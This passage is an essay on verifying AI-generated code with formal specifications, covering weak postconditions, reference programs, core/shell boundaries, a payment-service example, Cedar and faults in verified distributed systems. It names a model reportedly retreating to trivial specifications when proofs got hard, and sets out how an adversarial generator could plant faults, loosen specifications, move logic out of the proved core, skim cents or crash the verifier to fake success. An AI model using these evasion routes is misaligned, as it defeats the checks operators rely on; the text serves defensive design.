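Vempaty and colleagues measured how often these failures happen. They first reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten samples for every problem in three collections of short exercises. For each sample that Dafny accepted, they ran a simple check for at least one postcondition that mentions a predicate or function from the separate specification file. They describe code that passes this check as "bound to its specification".

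| Collection | Problems | Samples Dafny accepted | Accepted samples with any postcondition | Accepted samples bound to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 228 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The model probably copied the worked example in the method's prompt, which has no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs. Dafny still proved some things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but for about nine in ten it proved no general statement about the answer.

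Vempaty and colleagues caution that the 1.9% comes from a check that looks only at names. It fails a method with a meaningful inline postcondition, such as "the result equals 2*x*", and passes one whose named predicate is always true. The 5.3% is the safer figure to quote, since a method without any postcondition has no theorem about its result. The study also used only one model and didn't test whether a different prompt would have changed the outcome.

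Their second experiment used their own pipeline, which rejects any component that fails the binding check. In an early audit of that pipeline, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed this check. They ran the pipeline on two sets of Rust problems. Among samples in which every component was verified and bound, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on MBPP-Rust, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on the LeetCode problems from VeriContest.

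Vempaty and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause. Weak specifications are the obvious possible cause, but a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves would produce failures that look the same.

The other 1,316 VeriContest samples passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their specifications. Some of the specifications that failed may differ from the benchmark's only in harmless ways. Even so, most of these working programs seem to have been proved against something other than the requirement, and testing the code alone would not have revealed this.

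### Running the postcondition

An operator can test a specification in much the same way as code. `MaxCorrect` should return true for the list [5, 3, 7] and the answer 7, and false for the same list and the answer 0. The weak version returns true both times, so it fails the second test. These tests don't require an implementation, so the operator can run them before the generator writes any code.

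Xie and colleagues automated the test with a tool called Post2Exe, which turns postconditions into runnable Rust. The test needs many wrong answers, which they got by asking an AI model for subtly broken versions of a correct program, making small mechanical edits to the program, and altering correct outputs. The median problem has about 2,600 wrong answers. The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions in a benchmark that human experts had already reviewed. One of these postconditions, for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

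In an example from Lahiri, experts also missed a mistake in the specification of a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The author had written "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" but needed "if and only if". Xie and colleagues found the same mistake in a problem about dividing ingredients between burgers, where the specification let the function report that no solution existed when one did.

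Some postconditions can't run, for example because they make a claim about infinitely many values. Post2Exe couldn't convert 152 of the 1,006 postconditions in VeriContest, and its failure rate rose from 5.3% for easy LeetCode problems to 18% for hard ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a similar evaluator with a third verdict, "indeterminate", for specifications that crash or time out.

Somebody also has to know the right answers. Xie and colleagues could take them from programs that the competition websites had accepted, but new software has no such programs. Lahiri suggests asking the user, but only where it matters. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a possible result to approve or reject. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.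 The study was small and used benchmark problems, but most people can judge a concrete example even if they can't read a formula.

These checks work against unintentional mistakes. An adversarial generator could write a postcondition that accepts wrong answers for a single account number, and testing it with 2,600 wrong answers would almost certainly miss the flaw, just as random tests miss a planted fault.

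### A slow program as the specification

As a shortcut, De Moura recommends using an inefficient but obviously correct program as the specification. For example, a slow program can find the maximum of a list by sorting it and taking the last element. One then proves that the fast program always gives the same answer as the slow one. LARK uses PyTorch on the same principle.

Serbanuta and colleagues give an example with more at stake, a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit. The real code has to check for overflow at every step. The reference version uses whole numbers of any size and compares the result with the 32-bit limit, so a reader can follow it without thinking about overflow.

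A reference program specifies one answer for every input, which rules out the empty-list trick. When a problem has several acceptable answers, correct code that picks a different one from the reference program can't be verified against it, but that failure is at least visible.

A worse problem is that the reference may contain the same mistake as the code. The reference for reversing digits is nearly the same loop as the real function, so anyone who misunderstood the task would probably get both wrong in the same way. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Each problem in its dataset can have both a logical postcondition and a program that decides whether the postcondition holds, with a proof that the two always agree. A human reviewer read all 300 problems in the test set without AI help. Of the 14 known specification errors in the set, nine were in problems that already had such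 a proof when the reviewer found them, so the program and the formula agreed but were both wrong.

Runnable specifications can also be too slow to test. Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote all 1,007 of VeriContest's specifications in a runnable form, but 169 couldn't finish their test suites, so an AI agent had to review those by reading them.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

The case for verified code relies heavily on the specification matching what was wanted. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of generated code with reading a 25-line specification. If specifications were usually that much shorter than the code, there would be little reason to dispute the case.

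They aren't the proportions in VeriContest, where the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33. `withdraw` is even less encouraging. Its original specification allowed a function that empties every account. A complete one would be

$$\text{withdraw}(b, a) = \begin{cases} b - a & \text{if } a \le b \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which is the function itself in different notation. Reviewing this is exactly as hard as reviewing the code. *The Specification Spectrum* goes further and argues that for a messy real application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. De Moura claims that specifications are easier to write than *optimised* implementations. These two views are compatible. A specification saves reading when the code is long because it is fast or intricate, like a compression library, and saves very little when the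 code is long because the requirements are.

Specifications can also be hard to read for reasons other than length. In the experiments in *STL* (2023), people tried to validate a system's behaviour from specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They did not find the specifications naturally easy to interpret, and experts in formal methods were overconfident about how readable they were. Preconditions and postconditions are simpler than temporal logic, so the result may not fully apply to them, but the 60 mistakes that Xie and colleagues' experts missed suggest that some of it does. An application's users have more difficulty than the experts. *FlowCheck* (2026) notes that people who don't program cannot easily inspect formal specifications, and offers them a much less expressive language for describing buttons, pages and where information goes.

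Review works to some extent. Xie and colleagues' experts spent about seven minutes on each problem and found 45 faulty specifications before the automated tests began. Two experts are considerably better than one. When they judged preconditions separately, they disagreed on only 13 of 1,006, and all 13 needed correction.

The proof checker can also help find some faults in the specification. *Vero* (2026) audited specifications by trying to prove that they were impossible to satisfy or contradicted each other, and found two rules for the same text-decoding function that could not both hold. No code could pass the proof check if its postconditions contradicted each other like this, so the fault would be discovered even without an audit. Contradictory preconditions would let any code pass, but an operator can rule them out by requiring a proof that at least one input satisfies them.

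It takes less work to review only a few properties that must always hold, and leave the rest of the behaviour to tests. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online-banking project in which nobody read the code line by line. One rule, about the conservation of money, and its proof stayed the same when the system grew from one-off payments to scheduled ones, so reviewers only have to get the rule right once. However, the AI sometimes silently dropped sections when a specification was longer than a few pages. A conservation rule by itself also permits many errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, which leaves the total amount of money unchanged.

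### When the generator writes the specification

If the generator writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, a successful proof establishes only that the code matches the generator's own specification. Even an honest generator can produce bad specifications this way. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python programs into a verification language and repair the translations until the prover accepted them. When a postcondition was hard to prove, the model fell back on the simplest specification available. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model and ten programs is a very small sample, but any system that rewards accepted proofs gives a generator the same incentive.

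Faulty code can also cause a model to generate the wrong specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 903 faulty programs submitted to programming contests. Each model received a program and its English requirement, but was not told that the program was wrong. If the specification is faithful, verification of a faulty program should fail. Each model wrote a specification that counted as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the others still failed verification for some reason, but across the three models 185 faulty programs passed. In 111 of these cases the specification described what the faulty program did instead of what was required, and in the other 74 it was too weak.

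These figures probably understate what current models can do. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning. Their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement, and it left many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications unclassified, some of which may have been fine. Specifications copied from faulty code are still worrying, because they look detailed and plausible to a reviewer.

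So it seems sensible to hide the code from whoever writes the specification. When Wang and colleagues tried this with correct programs, 9% passed verification, compared with 23% when the models saw only the code. But the specifications had to include loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and nobody can write those for a loop they haven't seen. An operator can instead have another party write the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, and have the generator add the invariants later as part of its proof.

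*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that writing a precise specification often takes more effort than verifying the implementation. Using a second AI model takes less effort, though models with similar training may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

A good reply to all this is that it shouldn't matter who drafts the specification. Operators already accept proofs from an author they don't trust. They can treat the specification similarly by reading it, running it on examples and freezing it before the generator starts on the code, so that it can't be loosened when the proof gets difficult. Misbehaviour that would have been buried in thousands of lines of code is then possible only if a much shorter text allows it. De Moura adds that a formal, public specification lets people audit choices that would otherwise stay hidden in the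 code.

This reply is convincing for a fallible generator but weaker for an adversarial one, because a specification can permit misbehaviour by leaving something out, and an omission leaves no suspicious line for a reviewer to spot. Experts missed 60 incomplete postconditions even in specifications that nobody had designed to fool them.

It helps to test a specification by asking other models for programs that satisfy it but still do something wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audits its specifications with such candidate programs. For one bug fix, a narrow specification took nine candidates to audit. A broader specification that also described the program's surroundings took twenty, and it was harder to write and harder to satisfy with a faulty program.

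An operator who assumes an adversary can also have two parties write postconditions independently and require a proof of both:

$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q_1(x, f(x)) \text{ and } Q_2(x, f(x))$$

Here *P* has to come from someone other than the generator, since a bad precondition would weaken both proofs. If the generator deliberately leaves a gap in its postcondition, *Q*₁, the code must still satisfy *Q*₂, the second author's postcondition. If either postcondition is too strict, the proof fails and people discover the problem. The second proof is cheap, at about a dollar for a small function. The arrangement fails only when both authors omit the same requirement, most likely a frame property, such as that reading a balance doesn't change it.

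## Where the line between core and shell is drawn

Writing and reviewing a specification takes people's time even when the proof costs a dollar, so somebody has to decide which components to specify. A component can enter the core only if somebody can specify it and it has no side effects. Whether verifying it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault could do, how often the requirement changes and what the proof costs. These criteria often conflict.

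The most common conflict arises when code that could do great harm also has an effect. An instruction telling a bank to pay out a million dollars is harmful enough if wrong to warrant a proof, but it can't go in the core because it is an effect. The usual solution is to split the component, as with the job that emails users with expired accounts. The core decides whether to pay, whom and how much, and a few lines of shell code send the instruction to the bank. Those lines are still dangerous, but there are very few of them to check.

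The criteria of harm and stability can also conflict. A shop's discount rules are easy to specify and mistakes in them cost money, but the shop may change them every week. Each change needs a new proof, which now takes little work, and a new review of the specification, which still takes a lot. One compromise is to prove only a property that should hold after every change, such as that no discount makes a price negative, and to test the rest. By contrast, a function that sorts a menu alphabetically is easy to specify and prove correct, but a fault in it does so little harm that a reviewer's time is better spent elsewhere.

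The effort a proof takes depends heavily on how much one tries to prove. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, survey more than 30 verified systems in real use. The proofs of functional correctness and security for seL4, which has a little over 10,000 lines, took 31.2 person-years. Quark, a web browser of 976,000 lines, took 0.83 person-years because its proof covers only security properties of the browser's small kernel. People did this work without today's AI provers, so the absolute figures are out of date, but proving a narrow property should still take less effort than proving full correctness.

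### A payment service

A service that moves money between its customers' accounts might have a transfer function, an invariant that no balance is ever negative, a parser for requests in JSON (a text format for structured data), a database adapter that loads and saves balances, a configuration file listing who may draw on which account, an audit log and a web page.

The transfer function takes a table of all balances in whole cents, the access rules and a request `t`. It returns a table and a result.

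```
def transfer(bal, rules, t):
    if t.amount <= 0 or t.source == t.dest:      return bal, REFUSED
    if t.source not in bal or t.dest not in bal: return bal, REFUSED
    if not allowed(rules, t.user, t.source):     return bal, REFUSED
    if t.amount > bal[t.source]:                 return bal, REFUSED
    new = bal.with_balance(t.source, bal[t.source] - t.amount)
    return new.with_balance(t.dest, bal[t.dest] + t.amount), DONE
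```

The function changes nothing outside itself, since `with_balance` returns an altered copy of the table. Its precondition is that every balance in the table is at least 0. Write $b_a$ for the balance of account *a* before the call and $b'_a$ for the balance afterwards. The main requirements are then

$$b'_a \ge 0 \quad \text{for every account } a$$

$$\sum_a b'_a = \sum_a b_a$$

$$b'_a < b_a \;\Rightarrow\; a = t.\text{source} \text{ and } \text{allowed}(\text{rules}, t.\text{user}, a)$$

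In words, no balance is negative, the total stays the same, and money leaves an account only if the user may draw on it.

The proof that the total stays the same has two cases. If the function refuses, it returns the old table. If it goes ahead, the source loses the amount, the destination gains it and every other account keeps its balance, so the changes cancel. This argument works only if the source and the destination are different accounts. If the generator had left out that check, a customer with 100 could send 30 to the same account. The function would first set the balance to 70, then overwrite it with 130, because the last line adds 30 to the balance in the old table. The total would rise by 30, so the property would be false and could not be proved.

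The three requirements still permit bad code. A function that refuses every request satisfies them, and so does one that pays the money to the generator's accomplice. The specification must therefore also describe the function's behavior exactly. The result must be `DONE` if and only if the request passes all the checks, and in that case the source loses exactly the requested amount, the named destination gains it and nothing else changes. Like the complete specification of `withdraw`, this description nearly repeats the code, so the two could share a mistake. The three requirements can still expose such a mistake. For example, if both the description and the code mishandled payments from an account to itself, the conservation proof would fail.

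*Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad* (2025) offers a precedent for a core like this. It describes a Dafny proof that a refund in a capped sale never exceeds the buyer's deposit. The proof also bounds how much money rounding can lose when the system converts an amount and then converts it back. It had to start from basic facts about multiplying and dividing whole numbers, so adding currency conversion to the payment service would make that service's proofs harder.

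The rest of the service divides up like this:

| Component | Where it goes | What nobody has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer function and balance invariant | Core | That the balances it receives are the real ones |
| JSON parser | Core, if the format is strict | That the request came from the user it names |
| Database adapter | Shell | That it loads and saves the right numbers |
| Configuration file | Shell, with a solver checking each version | That the rules are what the account owners want |
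| Audit log | Core composes each entry, shell writes it | That the entry reaches the disk and stays there |
| Web page | Mostly shell | That the page shows the amount it will send |

The gaps in the right-hand column are serious. The authorisation property refers to `t.user`, which the login code in the shell supplies. If that code identifies one customer as another, the first can spend the second's money without violating any theorem. The balance invariant holds after any number of transfers, but only if nothing except `transfer` changes a balance.

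The operator can close some gaps without proving anything about the shell. If a customer's connection drops and the phone sends the same request again, the service pays twice, and both payments satisfy the specification. To prevent this, the operator can give every request a unique number, add the list of used numbers to the core's state, and require `transfer` to refuse repeats. That moves the decision about duplicates into the core, though the shell still has to save the list.

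### Parsers

A JSON parser is a pure function that turns text into either a request or an error, so effects don't keep it out of the core. Parsing mistakes also matter, because if the parser reads 80 as 8000, `transfer` will move 8,000 even though its proof is valid. *The Specification Spectrum* lists JSON parsing with databases and caching among the less predictable processes that a verified core has to deal with. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, recommends pushing the boundary as far towards the raw input as possible, which would put the parser in the core.

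The harder problem is deciding what to prove. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, left the parsers for Amazon's access-rule language without a formal model, partly because it was unclear what they could prove about one. A common choice is a round trip, in which printing a request *r* as text and parsing the text gives back *r*:

$$\text{parse}(\text{print}(r)) = r$$

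In *Formally verified CRUD*, Butcher proves a theorem of this kind about the links in a web application written in Lean. Butcher describes the printer and parser as perfect inverses, but the theorem covers only one direction, because it applies only to text that the printer could have produced. An attacker can send other text, such as a request that contains the amount twice, first as 80 and then as 8000. The round-trip theorem doesn't rule out a fraud filter reading the first amount while the parser reads the second.

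An operator can close this gap by requiring both directions:

$$\text{parse}(x) = r \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{print}(r) = x$$

The parser must now reject any text *x* that the printer would not have written. A reviewer needs to read only the printer, which is usually much simpler than the parser. However, the service will refuse harmless variations, such as an extra space or reordered fields. That is fine if the operator also writes the app that sends the requests, but it would be a nuisance for a public service with many kinds of client.

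### Access rules in configuration

In the theorem about authorised transfers, "authorised" means allowed by the rules in the configuration file. If those rules let everybody draw on every account, the theorem still holds, even though a thief could transfer out all the money.

Cedar, the language that Disselkoen and colleagues helped build at Amazon Web Services (AWS), is for writing rules like these. Each policy permits or forbids some kind of request. The system allows a request only if at least one permitting policy matches it and no forbidding policy does. If evaluating a policy causes an error, the system ignores that policy. So if a forbidding policy misspells `owner` as `pwner`, the system skips it and may allow requests that the policy was meant to block.

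Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks policies against a declaration of the attributes that exist. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that if their model of the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error such as this one, as long as requests match the declaration.

Policies can be free of errors and still not be sensible. To help operators check them, *Cedar* (2024) describes translating policies into a restricted logic in which an automatic solver can settle every question. After editing a set of policies, an operator can use the solver to look for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If no such request exists, the two versions are equivalent.

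For the payment service, the operator could write one permanent requirement, that only owners may draw on personal accounts, and run the solver on every new version of the file. People could then keep editing the rules without writing proofs. This works only because Cedar is a deliberately limited language. If the file could contain arbitrary code, no solver could always determine whether it met such a requirement.

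### Concurrency

The conservation theorem covers one call to `transfer`, but a real service handles many requests at once. Suppose Ann has 100 and two requests arrive together, one sending 80 to Ben and the other sending 80 to Cara. The adapter loads Ann's balance for both requests before saving either result. Each call receives a balance of 100, approves the payment and returns a new balance of 20 for Ann. The adapter saves both results, so Ann has 20 and Ben and Cara have each gained 80. The total across the three accounts has risen by 80, even though each call conserved the total of the balances it was given.

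The operator can have the database handle transfers one at a time, or attach a version number to each balance and save a result only if that number hasn't changed since the balance was loaded. Either approach requires the database to perform some operation indivisibly, and the core's proof has to assume that it does.

Midspiral, a group that builds verification tools for web developers, has applied this idea to an application in which several people edit shared data. Users may act on out-of-date copies, and the server reconciles their changes. According to Midspiral's *New Post*, every change passes through a single verified gate, which is compiled Dafny code running on the server. The proof shows that every action the gate accepts preserves the application's invariants, whatever order the actions arrive in. So an application that can send every change through one place doesn't have to leave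 concurrency in the shell.

That condition excludes some applications. Midspiral lists peer-to-peer systems, which have no central server where the gate could go, as an open question. It also lists text editors, whose state changes continuously, and schema migrations, which change the format of stored data. The existing theorem is about data in the old format, so someone has to prove that the migration also preserves the invariants. Otherwise, the new code may start from a state that its precondition excludes.

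### User-interface state

Besides drawing the page, a user interface keeps track of things like the items in a basket or the steps that the undo button can reverse. One can treat this part as a pure function that takes the current state *s* and an action *a*, such as a click, and returns the next state. To show that an invariant Inv always holds, it is enough to prove that

$$\text{Inv}(s_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Inv}(s) \Rightarrow \text{Inv}(\text{step}(s, a)) \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a$$

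where $s_0$ is the initial state. If Inv is "no quantity in the basket is negative", the proof has to show, among other things, that removing an item from an empty basket does nothing. After that, no sequence of clicks can produce a negative quantity.

Midspiral has built small applications this way. One is a timer for people giving talks, made with the web framework React. Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* describes a single verified file that contains the timer's state machine, which has 17 kinds of action, and its undo and redo history. The code that draws the timer is outside the proof, so it could display the wrong number of minutes even when the underlying state is correct.

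Some of the code that draws the page can have proofs too. If a customer's name contains web code, a page that inserts the name unchanged may run that code in other customers' browsers, an attack known as cross-site scripting. Butcher's application escapes such text by replacing the dangerous characters, and a theorem guarantees that the escaped text contains no angle brackets or double quotes. The theorem doesn't require the function to preserve the rest of the text, so a function that always returned a blank would satisfy it. It also helps only if the application escapes text everywhere it should, and Butcher points to further theorems for that. In the payment service, these theorems would remove one way of attacking the page, but they wouldn't stop the page from showing a payment of 80 and sending one of 8,000.

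### A proved model and tested code

Sometimes a team wants a proof about an important component but doesn't want to run code written in a proof language. For Cedar, Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a simple model of each main component in Lean and proved theorems about the model. They then wrote the production code separately in Rust and tested whether it behaved the same as the models.

The models of the evaluator, authoriser and validator take 1,673 lines, and the proofs take another 5,714. The same components take about 11,600 lines in Rust. One theorem is that a request is refused whenever a forbidding policy matches it, and another is that the order of the policies makes no difference. The theorems apply only to the models. To check that the Rust code agrees with the models, AWS uses differential testing, which feeds the same random inputs to both and reports any disagreement. Each test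 runs for six hours every day, and most generate millions of inputs in that time.

If a random test program generates policies and data independently, the policies mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the test exercises little besides error handling. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore generate a declaration of the possible data first, then matching data, then policies that refer to it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in these policies were just "true" or "false" in a typical run. Another method of generating expressions reduced the equivalent figure to 9.7%.

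Disselkoen and colleagues report the following bugs:

| How the bugs came to light | Number | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the Lean proofs | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | 6 in authorisation, 4 in the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | 6 in the parser, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the validator |

The 21 bugs found by testing varied in seriousness. In two of the comparisons, the Rust code and the model merely used different names for the same functions. In another, the model was wrong because it rejected a valid internet address. But some of the bugs matter in access control. For example, the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers, which the model rejected. Different programs can read such an address differently. The direct tests were also useful before a proof existed, since all three validator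 bugs they found violated a property that the team later proved for the model.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. Three came from malformed inputs, which the tests didn't systematically produce, and three were in functions or features that the tests never called. The other three needed inputs that random generation never produced or was very unlikely to produce. One of those three would make the validator run forever on a particular input, and the team found it only when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

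These last three show the method's weakness against an adversarial generator. A hostile author of the Rust code would deliberately make it fail on a rare input, which six hours of random testing a day would almost certainly miss, and the proofs about the model would not help. This middle tier therefore suits a generator that makes mistakes but is not hostile. An operator who suspects hostility should treat the production code as part of the shell.

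The operator could also run the Lean model in production. Disselkoen and colleagues found that the Lean authoriser took a median of 6 microseconds per test case, compared with 10 for the Rust one, so speed is not an obstacle. They chose Rust because few developers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and the C code it generates is hard to debug. Proving the Rust code correct directly was also impractical, because the tools of the time couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. The objections to both approaches look weaker now that AI models write Lean fluently and Serbanuta and colleagues can verify small Rust programs, though Cedar is far larger than a competition problem. The operator could instead run both versions on every live request and refuse the request if they disagree. This would catch a planted fault when it fired, as long as both versions received the same parsed input.

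Amazon used the stricter method for a different authorisation engine. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how the team replaced a Java engine with one they wrote and proved in Dafny, then compiled to readable Java, so the production code is generated from the proved code. They still checked the new engine against 10¹⁵ samples from production, because a proof couldn't establish that the specification matched the old engine's behaviour.

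### When the generator draws the line

So far, this section has assumed that whoever draws the line applies the criteria in good faith. In Fang and Xiong's pipeline, the generator draws it, because its own coding plan lists the operations that will stay in C++. The generator can therefore bypass the proof gate by assigning any operation to the shell instead of proving it.

A fallible generator might do this innocently. Suppose the payment service charges a fee with complicated rounding, and the proof keeps failing. The agent moves the fee calculation into the database adapter, where it only has to pass tests, and truthfully reports that everything in the core has a proof. An adversarial generator could add a "rounding correction" to the adapter that moves one cent of every payment to an account it chose, and `transfer` would still satisfy its specification. A target for the proportion of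 proved code would make this worse, because the generator could meet it by adding unneeded functions that are easy to prove.

One safeguard is a fixed list of properties that the generator must prove, written by someone else before it starts. The properties should be about the data rather than particular functions. Proving that "`transfer` conserves the total" still lets the generator change balances elsewhere, so the list should instead require that "no operation changes the total unless money enters or leaves the service." Proving this broader property requires ensuring that every change to the balances comes from the core, for example by putting a fixed component in front of the database that accepts changes only from the core.

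Midspiral's tools come closest to this in practice. One of them, LemmaScript, lets programmers write ordinary TypeScript, a common language for web applications, with specifications in the comments. The project owner lists the files that must pass verification, and an automatic check verifies them whenever someone proposes a change to the main code. With Dafny, an AI model writing proofs may only add to the translated code, so it can't make a proof easier by deleting a requirement from the translation. But the list doesn't specify which properties must be proved, so a generator could move the fee calculation into an unlisted file, or weaken the specifications in a listed one, and still pass the check. An operator who distrusts the generator would have to deny it write access to the list and the specifications.

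Lemmafit, an earlier tool from the same group that Midspiral released in March 2026, takes effect at the planning stage. As Fernanda explains in *New open tool*, Claude first plans the application. Lemmafit then instructs Claude to write the logic in a language that supports verification. The user interface can reach this logic only through a set of prepared functions and isn't supposed to duplicate it. This counters the habit of scattering decisions through the interface code. However, Claude still writes the plan, so it has considerable influence over what counts as logic. The first version worked only for new projects.

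A different person or a trusted model could instead do the routing from the written requirements, before any code exists. For the payment service, that would mean drawing up the table above, which is much less work than reviewing the program. The operator could also reverse the default and put everything in the core unless the generator gives a reason that a reviewer accepts. Simple rules would make evasion easier to spot. For example, the operator could forbid arithmetic on amounts of money in the shell, and an automatic scan could flag most violations. The generator might disguise the arithmetic to get past the scan, but a reviewer who found the disguise would have reason to be suspicious.

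No published trial seems to have tested these routing rules against a generator that is trying to evade them. The nearest evidence is Koomullil's experiment, in which an AI agent proposed actions on files and a small checked program permitted or blocked each one according to conditions written in advance. The program blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them. The operator could use the log to find which conditions needed extending, but only after those actions had succeeded. A fixed list of properties for the core would probably have similar gaps at first, and a generator that knew the list could look for them before anyone else did.

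## Where faults have been found in partly verified software

Programs with a proved core and unproved surroundings existed long before AI-written software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months studying three programs with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 faults, but none in the protocols that the proofs mainly covered.

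### Sixteen faults in three systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one server fails. The difficult part is the protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent when messages are lost or machines crash. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi are meant to show that clients get the same answers they would get from a single server handling one request at a time. Chapar's proof is meant to show a weaker guarantee, that no client sees an effect without its cause.

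A thin layer of unproved code connects each protocol to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues call it the shim layer, and in a split program it would be the part of the shell that interacts directly with the core.

| Where the faults were | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Five in communication, three in using the disk, three in handling size limits |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two tools reported success when the prover hadn't finished, and a packaging error stopped the prover from starting |
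| Specifications | 2 | One let a request take effect twice, and one tested a condition that was always true |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The theorems about these systems all have the same form:

$$\text{the shim behaves as assumed} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{clients get consistent answers}$$

If the left side is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer tells anyone anything about the running program.

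Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. If a client sends `PUT balance 80`, the network may deliver `PUT bal` first and `ance 80` a moment later. The server reads incoming data with the system call `recv`, which returns whatever has arrived, in this case `PUT bal`. Verdi's shim treated the result of one call as the whole request, so it tried to decode the fragment and crashed. The repair is to store the pieces until the request is complete. The crash doesn't contradict the theorem that Verdi never gives a wrong answer, because a server that is down gives no answers.

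Chapar had a fault that did produce wrong answers. Its servers send each other changes over UDP, a network protocol that may deliver a packet twice. In a reworded version of Fonseca and colleagues' test case, one client sets `question` to "none" and then to "lunch?". A second client reads "lunch?" and sets `answer` to "yes". The network then delivers the first packet to a third server again, and the server resets `question` to "none". A client of that server sees the answer "yes" but not the question it answers.

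Each change that Chapar receives carries a record of the changes that must come before it, and the server waits until it has applied those. This check catches a change that arrives too early but not one that arrives twice, because the server has already applied everything that had to precede it. The algorithm's designers had assumed a reliable network, on which the check is sufficient. Chapar's developers replied that consistency holds as long as the network has the properties their model gives it, which is correct, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

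The other shim faults are less subtle. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but didn't escape line breaks inside a command's arguments, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server then sent two replies where the client expected one, and every later reply was one place out, so a request for the first value returned the second. In another case, a restarting server that couldn't open its saved data, perhaps because too many files were open, proceeded as if it had none and answered as if nothing had happened before the restart.

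One of the eleven faults was in a function that a tool had generated from proved code. The function builds a list of missing log entries and calls itself once per entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory (the space a program uses to keep track of unfinished calls) and crashed. The proof covers which list the function returns but not how much memory it uses. So an operator can assume that a proved component's answers will satisfy the specification, but not that the component will keep running.

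IronFleet, which has the least unproved code of the three systems, had no shim faults. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, which ruled out the oversized messages that caused two of Verdi's crashes.

### False reports of success

IronFleet's build tool runs Dafny on each file and reads its output. Dafny printed a summary with the number of errors, then a separate message if the prover had crashed, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. The distributed package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover always crashed, the summary showed no errors, and the tool accepted any program, including ones that asserted something false. Similarly, interrupting Dafny on Linux or macOS made it report that the files had passed.

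These bugs were outside the part that reasons about proofs, so they are not soundness bugs like the ones in Lean's kernel, but they would still be serious in a proof gate. Fonseca and colleagues note that running out of memory could trigger the first one, and a hostile generator could easily submit a proof that uses up all the memory. A gate should therefore admit code only if it receives an explicit statement that the proof is complete, and treat a crash, a time-out or an unreadable message as a rejection.

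One of the two specification faults is disputed. IronFleet contains code that discards repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. This is the same gap that let the payment service pay a repeated request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't understand the theorem to cover it, and they added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues hadn't noticed the omission at first, even though they were reading the specification to find faults.

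### Why the protocols had no faults

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of faults found in the verified protocols to redundancy. A proved component can violate its intended properties only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. Honest authors rarely make two mistakes that match in this way, whereas a single mistake in the unverified shim is enough to cause a fault.

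This explanation depends on the author's honesty, because a generator that also writes the specification can make the two mistakes match on purpose.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 serious reports, 12 concerned protocols, with at least one in each system, so unverified protocols do go wrong in practice. Far more, 390, concerned management tools and single-machine data storage, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. A finished product built around one of these cores would probably have many more faults than the prototype did.

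The totals of 16 and 555 can't be compared directly, because the unverified systems are bigger and have many more users to report problems. Fonseca and colleagues don't make the comparison. Donaldson (2026) writes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of bugs a tester finds depends as much on how thoroughly others have already tested the program as on how clever the new test is.

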